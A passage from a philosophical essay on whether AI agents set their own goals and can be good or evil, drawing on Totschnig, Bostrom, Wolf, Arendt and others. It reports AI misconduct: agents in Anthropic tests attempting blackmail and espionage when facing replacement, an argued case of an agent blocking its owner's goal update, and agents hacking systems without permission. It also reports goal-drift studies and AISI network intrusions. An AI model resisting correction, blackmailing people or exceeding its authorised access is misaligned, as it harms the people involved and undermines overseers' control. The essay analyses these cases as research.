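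Totschnig thinks two obvious objections to the goal-preservation argument are inconclusive. The first is that people change their final goals, as when somebody gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders answer that she never had a single final goal, because evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences. The second is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Turning the universe into paper clips looks mad to us, but Bostrom replies that a machine need not share that judgement.

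Bostrom's reply relies on his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Totschnig disputes the underlying assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world, and argues that the two are connected in two ways.

The first concerns meaning. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of other things it knows, so its understanding of the goal may change as it learns. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clip. If the machine concludes that it doesn't, it will stop long before it has consumed the universe. Technical definitions have the same problem. Scientists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second,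 and those terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. An agent from an earlier century might have had a goal about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, and would have had to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

The delivery program would meet smaller versions of this problem. It may have to determine whether a parcel counts as delivered if a thief takes it from the doorstep. If it works out what the firm meant by "delivered", it has only learned more about a goal that somebody else set. But if the firm never thought about thieves, the program has to settle what the goal includes. Richardson calls this specifying an end, and it is at least a small part of setting one. Totschnig goes further and counts the whole process of learning and reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes. That seems too strong,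 because a program can surprise its owner by misunderstanding him.

His second argument concerns validity, and he considers it incontrovertible. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised, rather than pursue any goal people gave it. Totschnig considers four answers to the old philosophical problem of where those values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects the machine to change its original goal under all four.

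The weak point is the step from understanding to motivation. A historian can understand why medieval knights thought honour worth dying for without wanting to die for it. A machine might likewise understand that people expect goals to rest on values, agree that no value supports making paper clips, and keep making them. Hume would have expected this, since he thought that beliefs alone don't move anybody to act. Bostrom adds that his thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them fully.

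Totschnig could answer that such a machine wouldn't have a general understanding of the world. But that builds sensitivity to values into his definition of general intelligence, and leaves open whether very capable machines will have that sensitivity. The fourth answer, that values come from an agent's own will, is the hardest for him. If the machine wills the making of paper clips, it is difficult to see what it could learn that should make it change that goal.

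Segerdahl (2022), writing on the Ethics Blog of a Swedish research centre, suspects that the whole debate amounts to projecting human self-images onto future machines, and wonders whether finding the right image is a meaningful aim. The suspicion is fair about Totschnig's second argument, because the only evidence that understanding a goal's lack of support leads anyone to give it up comes from people.

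### Dennis on imperfect optimisers

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She doubts that advanced AI systems will be pure maximisers. A system with little time may take the first option that is good enough. One that must allow for risk may prefer a small, safe reward to a larger, uncertain one. In AI planning, a goal is often a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips, so there is nothing to maximise.

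No system can predict everything, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A system might therefore change its utility function by accident, through an action it expected to leave the function unchanged. Dennis thinks some systems might even change their utility functions on purpose, because they don't simply select whatever their model rates highest.

Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable goal at all. She imagines a hierarchy in which a higher utility function, serving humanity, selects the lower ones. When the world has enough paper clips, the system stops making them and starts making something else that people need. Totschnig would presumably say that this system isn't fully autonomous, because its top function never changes. Dennis answers that many people would call it fully autonomous based on its behaviour, and that philosophers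 haven't settled what "autonomous" means.

Her point about imperfect prediction shows that an optimiser's objective can change, but such changes need not involve goal autonomy. Someone who becomes a compulsive gambler after a head injury has a new goal, but she didn't set it. Nor did the delivery program that rewrites itself through ignorance set its new goal. To have goal autonomy, a system would have to revise its goal because of something it considered a reason against it.

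The dispute depends mostly on whether an agent judges everything, including its own goal, by one present objective. If it does, the goal-preservation argument works, and the argument allows only changes that serve the present goal. If an agent has several standards and none overrides all the others, the argument fails, because the agent can use some of its standards to criticise another. Defenders of the argument practically concede this when they explain people's changes of heart by the mixture of motives in the human mind. They consider the mixture a defect, but it also allows a person to revise her ends one at a time, as Neurath's sailors rebuild their ship at sea.

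Suppose the delivery program's overall score gives equal weight to three standards: parcels, accidents and drivers' rest. Its designer adds a rule that whenever giving one standard less weight would improve results on the other two, the program cuts that weight by a tenth. Hurrying harms both safety and rest, so the weight on parcels shrinks, even though the firm built the program to deliver them. A strict maximiser of the overall score would block the change, because it would predict a lower score by its present weights. This program makes the change anyway, because its rule for changing weights doesn't have to improve that score.

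The designer's rule itself never changes, but it only governs how the program revises its ends and doesn't give it an end to pursue. The program still falls well short of what Totschnig has in mind, since it adjusts numbers without any view about whether parcels are worth caring about. Only tests can show whether existing language models have one settled objective or a jumble of them.

### Systems that set their own tasks

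Some AI systems already generate their own goals. Researchers in open-ended learning build systems that keep finding new things to learn without a fixed list of tasks. One common approach is to have the system practise whatever it is improving at fastest. For example, a warehouse robot might have three tasks available, with success rates that rose over the past hour from 10% to 12% for stacking cups, from 40% to 60% for opening drawers, and from 95% to 96% for pushing boxes. It chooses drawers because that gain, 20 percentage points, is the largest. Once it opens drawers reliably, it stops improving at that task and moves on, perhaps to one that nobody had thought of.

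In the version Everitt and colleagues describe, a knowledge-seeking agent's utility is one minus the probability it gave to its own history. It gets 0.1 for a history it had considered 90% likely and 0.8 for one it had considered 20% likely, so it looks for experiences it can't yet predict, without anyone telling it what to investigate.

These systems do more than find a path to a destination that a person entered. The robot's designers may never have considered drawers, and someone watching it for a day wouldn't see it heading for any one place. But both systems adopt and drop goals by a rule that people wrote and the systems never reconsider. Totschnig makes this point about an earlier model whose creators defined autonomy as setting and maintaining one's own "agenda of goals". The agent in that model chose its goals by a preference ordering it received from outside, so he classes them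 as subordinate goals. Voyager's tasks in Minecraft are subordinate in the same way.

The robot therefore lacks goal autonomy as defined here. It is choosing a route under a higher rule, through possible skills instead of roads. A child who opens every drawer in the kitchen is also acting on a curiosity she didn't choose, and requiring a chooser to have chosen all her standards would start Strawson's regress again. But the child may later decide that knowing what is in other people's drawers isn't worth the intrusion, while the robot has no standard by which it could conclude that learning quickly is a bad reason to do something.

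### Who can take the goal back

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper, classifies AI agents by whether anybody holds a mandate over them, rather than by where their goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on behalf of a person, the principal, who can revoke it. An agent with a principal is delegated, and one without a principal is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside.

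On Ferreira's account, a self-driving car acts under delegation if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, provided the car counts as an agent. To count as one, it needs perception, commitments, some way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback. It would still act under delegation if it suggested the destination, as long as the owner could refuse. Ferreira counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent, although people gave it the aim of winning. Totschnig would deny that this program is fully autonomous, because it can't change that aim.

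The two accounts give different verdicts because they serve different purposes. Ferreira wants to know who is answerable for what an agent does. That is the principal while a mandate is in force, and the agent's current owner otherwise. For a passenger or a regulator, answerability may well matter more than the history of the car's objective, but it doesn't show whether the agent sets its own ends. A lawyer acts under a mandate that her client can withdraw at any time, yet she has ends of her own and chooses how to argue the case. Anyone who says AI makes no choices because humans remain in charge would have to say the same about her.

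A mandate is also a matter of entitlement, which Ferreira separates from the practical power to shut an agent down. The goal-preservation argument explains why the distinction matters. Suppose the delivery firm decides to add the penalty for accidents, and the program learns of the plan while its objective still counts only parcels. It expects to deliver 100 parcels if the update fails and 90 if it succeeds, so it has reason to block the update if doing so would lose it fewer than 10 parcels. Omohundro warned that a powerful system would treat barriers against changing itself as problems to solve, and it would have the same reason to treat its owner's update that way. The firm would still be entitled to change the objective, but it would keep control only if the program couldn't prevent the update or had been designed to accept it.

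## Whether fixed goals rule out good and evil

Premise 5 is that something that cannot choose its goals cannot be good or evil. Before testing this, we need to know what "good or evil" describes. Suppose the delivery program sends a van past a school at 50 kilometres an hour to save a minute, and the van hits a child. Someone who calls this evil might be judging the outcome, the act, the agent or the agent's character.

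| Object of judgement | Question about the delivery program | Does the claim deny it to the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Was it bad that the van hurt a child? | No |
| Act | Was it wrong to send the van that way at that speed? | Unclear |
| Agent | Does the program deserve blame? | Yes |
| Character | Is the program callous? | Yes |

In ordinary life, one of these judgements often applies when another does not. A patient may die although her surgeon did nothing wrong. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing, but she may deserve no blame. A kind man who shouts at his children one evening deserves some blame, but he is not therefore cruel.

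People who make the claim all deny that a machine could deserve praise or blame, or have a good or evil character. They accept that machines can do damage, and some don't deny that a machine's act can be evil. The Dalhousie blog post, for example, allows that everybody might agree that such an act was evil. Others would say that only a moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, so the program merely caused an accident for which people may be to blame.

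### Wrongful means to a lawful end

A dispatcher tells a courier to get a blood sample to a hospital by noon. The courier is running late, so he drives along the pavement and knocks somebody over. He didn't set the goal, and it was a good one, but most people would blame him because he chose to drive on the pavement. They would also blame the dispatcher if nobody could have met the deadline by road.

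Some philosophers compare software to people who act for others. Fabio Tollon discusses their work in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, a paper in the 2019 journal issue *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman call programs that trade shares "surrogate" agents, because they do what a stockbroker used to do for a client. The client wants the shares and the surrogate finds a way to buy them. Human surrogates such as lawyers must also follow rules, and a lawyer who forges a document to win her client's case has done wrong, even if the client deserved to win. Johnson and Noorman don't extend the comparison that far, because they think a program's range of actions depends entirely on its designers' intentions, while a lawyer's actions aren't determined in this way.

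A defender of premise 5 has a better answer to the courier case, based on the word *cannot* in the premise. The dispatcher gave the courier his goal, but the courier could have turned the job down. A fair test needs someone who can't give up her goal.

Suppose a mother can't stop caring whether her son lives, and she steals another child's medicine to save him. We may sympathise, but few people would say she is beyond praise or blame because she could not have had a different goal. She could have left the medicine and still wanted her son to live. To judge her, we ask whether she could have refrained from stealing, which doesn't depend on whether she could have changed her goal.

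This is a counterexample to premise 5 as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the delivery program did anything wrong. The mother knows that the other child needs the medicine, and she could have held back for that reason. The five-road program avoids the school only if somebody enters a penalty, and it has no information about why. An AI agent built on a language model is a harder case, because it may produce a sentence about the other child's need before it acts. If such an agent can't be blamed, the reason can't simply be that people fixed its goal.

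### Eichmann and the goals of others

Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961 and hanged him the following year. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who covered the trial, described a man who had hardly any motive beyond his own career, talked in clichés, and could not think from anybody else's standpoint. She did not think he was a monster, and she called what she had described the banality of evil.

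Arendt reports that Eichmann told the court something similar to premise 5. He claimed that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, but that once his superiors charged him with carrying out the Final Solution, he consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds. Other people had set the goal, and he arranged the trains. The judges convicted him, and Arendt agreed that he deserved to hang. She argued that obedience and support are the same thing in politics. She also rejected the excuse that he had been only a cog in a machine, because a court tries even a cog as a human being.

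Some historians reject Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth drew on recordings and papers from his years in hiding in Argentina, where he boasted of his part in the killing and regretted that it had not gone further. If she is right, Eichmann had made the goal his own and isn't an example of someone who merely took his goals from others. But the man Arendt described is still a useful test case, even if the real Eichmann was different. Few readers who accept her portrait think such a person would be innocent. If anything, his indifference to what the trains were for makes him worse.

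So evil requires neither hatred nor a goal of one's own, and showing that an AI system has no malice isn't enough to clear it. But Arendt condemned Eichmann for failing to think, and she assumed that he could have thought. Nobody condemns a railway timetable for failing to think, because it can't. Before comparing an AI agent with Eichmann, we would need evidence that the agent could take the victims into account, and the example provides none.

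### A will that cannot do wrong

In his *Groundwork*, Kant describes a being that can't choose bad ends and is perfectly good. A holy will, such as God's, has no desires that conflict with the moral law, so it always wills what the law requires. Kant says that "ought" is out of place for such a will, because commands are for beings who might disobey them. He doesn't regard the inability to will evil as a defect.

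If Kant is right, goodness doesn't require the ability to be bad. This counts against the common thought that a machine with a built-in safeguard can't be good because it could not have done harm. But his example of a holy will doesn't refute premise 5, because nobody gave that will its law. It wills the law because it is fully rational.

If the delivery firm's engineers make it impossible for the program to use the school street, the program will avoid that street as reliably as a holy will would, but for a reason that has nothing to do with children. It would avoid the road to the hospital just as reliably if the engineers had blocked that road by mistake. On Kant's view, then, a fixed goal wouldn't prevent a machine from being good, but the way the goal became fixed might. His example doesn't show whether a machine with a fixed goal could be evil, because a holy will is unable to will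 evil.

### Seeing and answering moral reasons

The philosopher Susan Wolf's account of responsibility helps with all these cases. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), she notes that we are praising somebody when we say he "cannot tell a lie". She concludes that people can deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they could not have done otherwise, but that they deserve blame only if they could have done the right thing.

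Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) introduces JoJo, the favourite son of a cruel dictator. JoJo grows up with his father and comes to share his values. As an adult, he has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim, and on reflection he approves of what he does. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that any of it is wrong. In her terms, he lacks sanity, which requires the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

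On Wolf's account, JoJo is excused because he can't see that torture is wrong, not because his father supplied his goals. If he had grown up with the same ambitions but could still see that it is wrong, he would be to blame for it. Arendt's Eichmann is a harder case. He deserves blame if he could have considered his victims and didn't, but not if he was as unable as JoJo to see that his actions were wrong. For machines too, the question is whether they can see that an act is wrong, not who set their goals.

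We can partly test for this ability. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to free up disk space, and it finds a large folder of photographs. In one version of the test, a note says the photographs are duplicates, and in the other, it says they are the only pictures of the user's late father. An agent that deletes the folder in both versions is not responding to a morally important difference. An agent that stops and asks in the second version is responding to it, at least in this case. To rule out a lucky guess, a tester would repeat the trial with other belongings and reworded notes.

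Critics answer that such tests show what a system does but not why. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes this objection from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character and practical wisdom behind it. It draws on Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp, who argue that a virtuous person's reasons have become part of her way of being, so she experiences a situation as calling for help or honesty. A self-driving car might behave just as she would, but only by following patterns its algorithms had inferred.

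The objection is reasonable about praise. A shop assistant who gives the right change only because the manager is watching does the right thing, but we don't admire him for it. But somebody has to explain what would make a machine's reasons the right ones. If the children's safety must itself lead the machine to slow down, further tests could provide evidence, for example by removing everything else that might have made it slow down. If the machine must experience the children's safety as important, no test of behaviour will be enough.

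### Feeling, consciousness and conscience

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the second answer in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are like zombies that seem to act morally. She reasons, roughly, that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, that something without feelings can't value anything, and that something that values nothing can't act for moral reasons. For an algorithm, she writes, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each.

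That is a fair description of the school penalty, which the program adds up like any other delay. It is less clear that feeling pain is necessary. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we still expect them not to hurt others. Véliz could answer that they know grief and humiliation and can work out from those what physical pain is like. Her argument would then require only that a moral agent have some feelings, which is easier to defend.

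The strength of Véliz's argument depends on what feelings do. If they give a person information about how bad something is for others, a machine might get that information from what people have written. The argument is strongest if feelings make a person care, because someone could know everything about another's pain and still be indifferent to it. It also implies that indifferent machines are not evil, because something that can't value anything can't be callous.

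In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma describes what he takes to be the standard view, that a moral agent can choose its actions freely and knows right from wrong. He argues that both abilities require consciousness, and that it makes no sense to praise or censure something without conscious states. He concludes that artificial moral agents are possible only if machines can be conscious.

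Himma's point about censure needs care, because blame can make sense even when its target can't experience it. We still blame Nero, who is dead, though he was conscious when he acted. The larger question is whether the two abilities depend on consciousness. A robot might foresee harm, correctly describe why the harm would be wrong, and change its plan because of that description. Someone who thinks the robot isn't conscious may still find it hard to say which of the two abilities it lacks. Himma would answer that it only appears to know right from wrong. This is plausible if knowledge requires an inner point of view, but assuming that it does comes close to assuming what he set out to prove.

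In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI systems have a moral conscience. He argues in section 99 that they don't judge good and evil, don't understand what a situation ultimately means, and bear no responsibility for the consequences of their outputs. He adds that they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't mature through relationships. He regards what engineers call learning as a statistical adjustment to data, without the inner growth that people gain from mistakes and forgiveness.

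Part of this restates the conclusion. An argument about conscience should establish that a machine bears no responsibility, so that claim can't also serve as evidence that the machine has no conscience. AI systems produce judgements about good and evil when users ask for them, so Leo must mean that these are not real judgements because they don't come from lived experience. He may be right, but in the preceding section he warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that the internal representations of current systems remain unknown. If so, it is hard to be certain that the systems "do not understand what they produce" without relying on his religious view of the person.

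Leo XIV writes that technology is not inherently evil, but that in practice it is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Every technical tool embodies priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimises. A system that treats some lives as less worthy is already at odds with human dignity before anybody puts it to a bad use. A school penalty of zero would be a small example. He bases the moral judgement on the machine's design rather than its conscience, and a user who only enters the destination may never see that design.

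### A body and a social life

Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Klagenfurt, thinks that engineers cannot program ethics into a machine. The Austrian magazine Wiener summarises his 2026 paper, *The Embodied Ethics Alignment Problem of AI*, in *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren* ("Conscience can't be installed"). Zwitter holds that ethics grows out of human existence, including people's bodies, vulnerability, emotions and social ties, and that reasoning and following rules, which machines do well, are not enough. He also notes that freedom, security, justice and well-being often conflict, and that many of these conflicts have no single correct answer that a machine could calculate.

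Zwitter separates two senses of "ethical". Developers can make an AI system ethical in the weak sense by training it to produce acceptable results. Being ethical in the strong sense means having moral agency, which requires a body and a place in society. The magazine compares the machine to a child who says sorry because his mother is standing next to him. The child begins to mean it only after he has grazed a knee and lost a friend.

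*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* defends a similar view from within robotics. It traces human ethical sensitivity to a development that begins before birth and includes education, contact with other people, and awareness of one's own limits and death. On this view, a robot would need to go through something like this development to behave decently.

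Both accounts may well be right about how people become ethical, but that doesn't rule out other ways of becoming ethical. Children often learn to count on their fingers, but fingers don't make a sum correct. Zwitter could answer that vulnerability is also what ethics is about, since people have duties to each other largely because they can hurt each other. But a moral agent could know that others are vulnerable without being vulnerable itself. To rule out such an agent, Zwitter needs something like Véliz's claim that one must have suffered to understand suffering.

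The German theologian Elmar Nass draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion. According to Kathpress' *Sozialethiker fordert Moral als Teil des KI-Codes* (September 2026), when AI agents recently hacked a target without permission, he responded that rules imposed from outside are not enough. He wants developers to build reasoned morality into the AI itself. Zwitter would presumably call the result ethical only in the weak sense. The two could still agree about what to build, because a system that refuses to hack for a well-modelled reason is safer than one that doesn't refuse, whether or not it has a conscience.

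Zwitter also comments on tests in which AI models attempted blackmail when their goals were under threat. He reads these attempts as a structural result of goal-directed optimisation rather than a sign of malice. His caution about attributing malice is sensible, but optimisation without malice can still be wrong. A manager who blackmails a colleague to protect her bonus does wrong even if she bears him no ill will and an economist could describe her act as optimisation. Eichmann, as Arendt describes him, did far greater wrong without malice. The AI models might instead be excused because they lack the abilities Zwitter describes in the rest of his paper.

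If any of these explanations is correct, machines may be neither good nor evil for a reason other than their fixed goals. On Véliz's view, a future machine that learned to rewrite its final goals would be no closer to moral agency unless it could also feel. On Wolf's view, a machine with a permanent goal might be a moral agent if it could recognise that certain means were wrong and avoid them for that reason.

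### Moral evil without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that artificial agents can be sources of moral good and evil without being responsible for it. Their agents need no minds or feelings, but they must interact with their surroundings, be able to change their own state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which they do so through experience. They define such an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil.

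Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what the observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. A delivery program that learns from its trips seems to change its rules to someone who sees only its routes, but the programmer who wrote the learning procedure sees it following one fixed rule. The five-road program doesn't learn, so it would fail the third condition even for someone who saw only its routes.

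They propose calling such an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is 20 kilometres an hour past a school. A program whose vans pass the school 10,000 times and exceed 20 once is evil by this definition, even if a faulty speed sensor caused the lapse. A more forgiving threshold might allow one lapse in 10,000 trips, but somebody has to decide how many lapses are acceptable, just as somebody had to choose the school penalty.

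The proposal lets people identify a dangerous system and correct, isolate or delete it without first settling whether it is conscious or who deserves blame. It also explains how a harmful act could come from the machine while people are responsible for it. But "evil" in this sense means little more than "breaks an important limit". A guard dog that bites a child would probably meet that definition, though few people would call the dog evil. Himma and Véliz would add that a definition of moral agency without understanding leaves out what the word "moral" is meant to convey.

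Johnson objects for another reason. According to Tollon, she holds that machines carry out functions whose targets humans set. She therefore counts computer systems as moral entities, since they have human intentions built into them and affect what people can do, but never as moral agents. Her position is an academic version of premises 1 and 5. In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), she and Keith Miller argue that choosing a level of abstraction can't settle whether a system is a moral agent, and that some levels are dangerous because they hide the people who make and run the system. They recommend describing computer systems in ways that keep them connected to those people.

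Tollon accepts Johnson and Noorman's idea of surrogate agency but criticises their use of "autonomy". He argues that if only beings who choose freely in some deep sense have moral agency, we would have to solve the problem of free will before we could say whether even humans have it. This is a fair objection to Johnson's word *never*, but her advice to keep designers in view doesn't depend on that word. A person could follow the advice and still leave open whether some future machine might be a moral agent.

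*Robots and AI are not one moral category* accepts that we can evaluate artificial agents at several levels without treating them as humanlike, but adds that engineering limits which levels make sense. A robot can collide with people or block their way, so its body and safety locks matter. A program that ranks job applications affects people through information, so the relevant evidence is about its data and its users. In either case, we should usually evaluate the machine together with company incentives, users and regulation.

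There is a similar disagreement about character. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* denies that AI systems can develop character or practical wisdom, and says they reflect the moral formation of their makers. *Virtues for AI* proposes "artificial virtues" for them, meaning excellent dispositions designed for systems quite unlike people. The two positions are compatible if "virtue" has a weaker meaning for machines. Reliably admitting uncertainty is a valuable disposition in a medical assistant, but whether the assistant is honest in the way a doctor is depends on whether honesty requires caring about the truth or about the patient.

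### Words that hide responsibility

Zwitter objects even to the words "wants", "understands" and "decides" when people apply them to AI. As the magazine Wiener summarizes his warning, describing AI this way attributes intentions to it that it does not have, and so can draw attention away from the people who develop, deploy and control it. The magazine gives the example of a company blaming an algorithm for the company's own decision. The critics of List who feared "responsibility evasion" had the same excuse in mind.

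But people can also avoid responsibility by denying that the machine decides. Suppose a council uses a program to rank applicants for housing. A family with a strong case ranks near the bottom, and the council tells them that the program merely calculates and has no opinions. That may be true, but this explanation makes the ranking look like a fact about the family when it reflects somebody's judgement about whose need is greatest. Leo XIV warns that the exclusion of vulnerable people can hide behind "a veneer of neutrality and objectivity", which makes it difficult to object.

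The supplier could use the denial too. It might say that it sold the council a mere tool, which pursued the goal the council had set. If the program had learned from old cases to put large families last, nobody at the council may have known. An investigator who insisted that the program only followed its instructions would end the inquiry too soon. To find out who should have known, the investigator has to start by admitting that the program selected among the applicants in a way the council never specified.

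Neither way of speaking makes the evasion inevitable. In taz's interview *IT-Ethik-Professorin über KI*, Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, discussed AI agents that had attacked other computer systems. She said the agents had no intentions and had found and used security holes while trying to complete their tasks. She also called AI a real danger and criticised AI companies for warning about it as if they were not responsible themselves. So one can deny that a machine has intentions and still hold its makers to account.

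People can say that the machine chose and still hold its makers to account, because one party's responsibility doesn't shrink when another party shares it. When two people rob a bank together, each can be fully guilty. Even if the housing program were a moral agent, the official who let it rank families without checking the results would be no less at fault. Leo XIV asks that people be able to identify who must justify a system's decisions, monitor them and remedy any harm. A family near the bottom of the list has more reason to care that the council names somebody who can explain and change the ranking than whether it says the program "decided" or "calculated" it.

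## What tests and incidents show about goals and means in current AI agents

Researchers have used AI agents built on language models to test premises 1 and 2, that humans set the goal and that the system finds only the means. In July 2026, such agents attacked a real company and real people while working on tasks humans had given them.

When an agent does something nobody wanted, people may have specified the goal badly, the agent may have adopted a harmful sub-goal, or training may have given it a final goal that nobody intended. Suppose a firm tells an agent to fetch a parcel, and the agent breaks into a garage to get it. If it stops once the firm tells it to use only the front desk, the firm had specified the goal badly. If it breaks into garages only when there is a parcel inside, breaking in was a sub-goal. If it keeps breaking into garages when there is nothing to fetch, training may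 have given it a final goal. Bad specification and harmful sub-goals often occur together, and both are compatible with premise 1, but a final goal acquired in training would contradict it.

### Losing an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. Their instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received simulated emails and news articles that favoured making money instead, but contained no direct instruction to change the goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent puts into stocks that suit the goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

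All four models drifted. With instructions that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that the agent should pursue only this goal and ignore the other. Part of the problem was therefore the shorter instructions, which didn't specify how much weight to give an unhappy investor.

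A harder version tested whether a sub-goal can turn into a final goal. The agent first had to make money, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched with hardly any drift even after 64 rounds of making money, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random text, drift still grew with the number of those messages. Random text could not have taught the agents to value money, so GPT-4o mini's drift doesn't show that it had come to value money for its own sake. The researchers take the result as suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and they make no claims about inner states.

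One of their observations does suggest that values acquired in training contributed to the drift. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an email saying that a change of course would help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which barely drifted in 30 rounds of pressure. But when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 rounds, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

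Some models identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. In one test, they put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. When GPT-5-mini took over from GPT-4o mini, it stopped drifting from the goal only if its instructions explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including existing holdings, for that goal.

Menon and colleagues also switched an agent's instructions to the opposite goal partway through. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. But it also picked up GPT-4o mini's drift, which an optimiser protecting its goal would not do. A tendency to continue whatever is already in the transcript would explain both results.

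Drift is an exception to premise 1, because the agent stops pursuing the goal humans set. But it is weak evidence of goal autonomy, since random text and another model's mistakes can cause it, just as arguments can.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Developers write instructions and reward rules, but nobody gives a model a ranking of all possible outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function, the kind of objective that Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect.

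Random answers can easily be consistent when there are few outcomes to compare. Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions, and six of the eight possible sets of answers fit a ranking. The other two are circular, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. With ten outcomes there are 45 questions, and random answers would fit a ranking only about once in ten million attempts. A model that is consistent over many outcomes, even with a few lapses, therefore isn't answering at random.

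Mazeika and colleagues report that models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable. They conclude that models develop value systems that their developers did not explicitly program. If so, training can produce something like a final goal.

But a consistent ranking need not be a goal. An actor who knew enough history could answer all 45 questions as Napoleon would have, without wanting any of the outcomes. A model trained on human writing might likewise reproduce a ranking that is common among writers. To show that a preference works as a goal, researchers would need to see the model give something up for it, for example by doing its assigned task worse to bring about an outcome it had ranked highly.

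### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested what agents do when something threatens their goals. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In an account excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed these acts to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

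Keeping its place in the company is a natural sub-goal for such an agent, because it can't finish its task once somebody has replaced it. This fits Zwitter's view that the blackmail attempts follow from goal-directed optimisation without malice. But the agent could also have acquired survival as a final goal in training, and Anthropic wrote that the variety of harmful behaviour may reflect a wide range of motives.

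A sceptic can object that the tests were contrived. The researchers wrote the executive's secret into the emails, and a model that has learned from thrillers may just be continuing a familiar kind of story about an affair and an imminent shutdown. If so, the tests reveal little about agents in ordinary offices, where such plots are rare. Even then, an agent that plays a blackmailer with a working email account sends a real threat. When Anthropic published its results, it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. By the summer of 2026, researchers had real incidents to study, though these came from tests that had gone wrong rather than from ordinary use.

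### A network with no planted route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that AISI told agents to gain administrative control of the network's research section and gave them no further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both made by OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. According to AISI, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

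Humans set the end here, as premise 1 says, and the agents adopted sub-goals to reach it. Unlike the five-road program, which received a map, these agents had to find out which routes were available. Premise 2 is still true if "finding the means" includes discovering the options, but the comparison with a satnav is then much weaker.

The agents used a route the designers didn't know about. A configuration mistake in a router let them reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. They stayed within the task, and the result is good evidence that they can find a route no human had laid out for them. It doesn't prove that the same models could break into a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and no human defenders were watching.

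### The Hugging Face break-in

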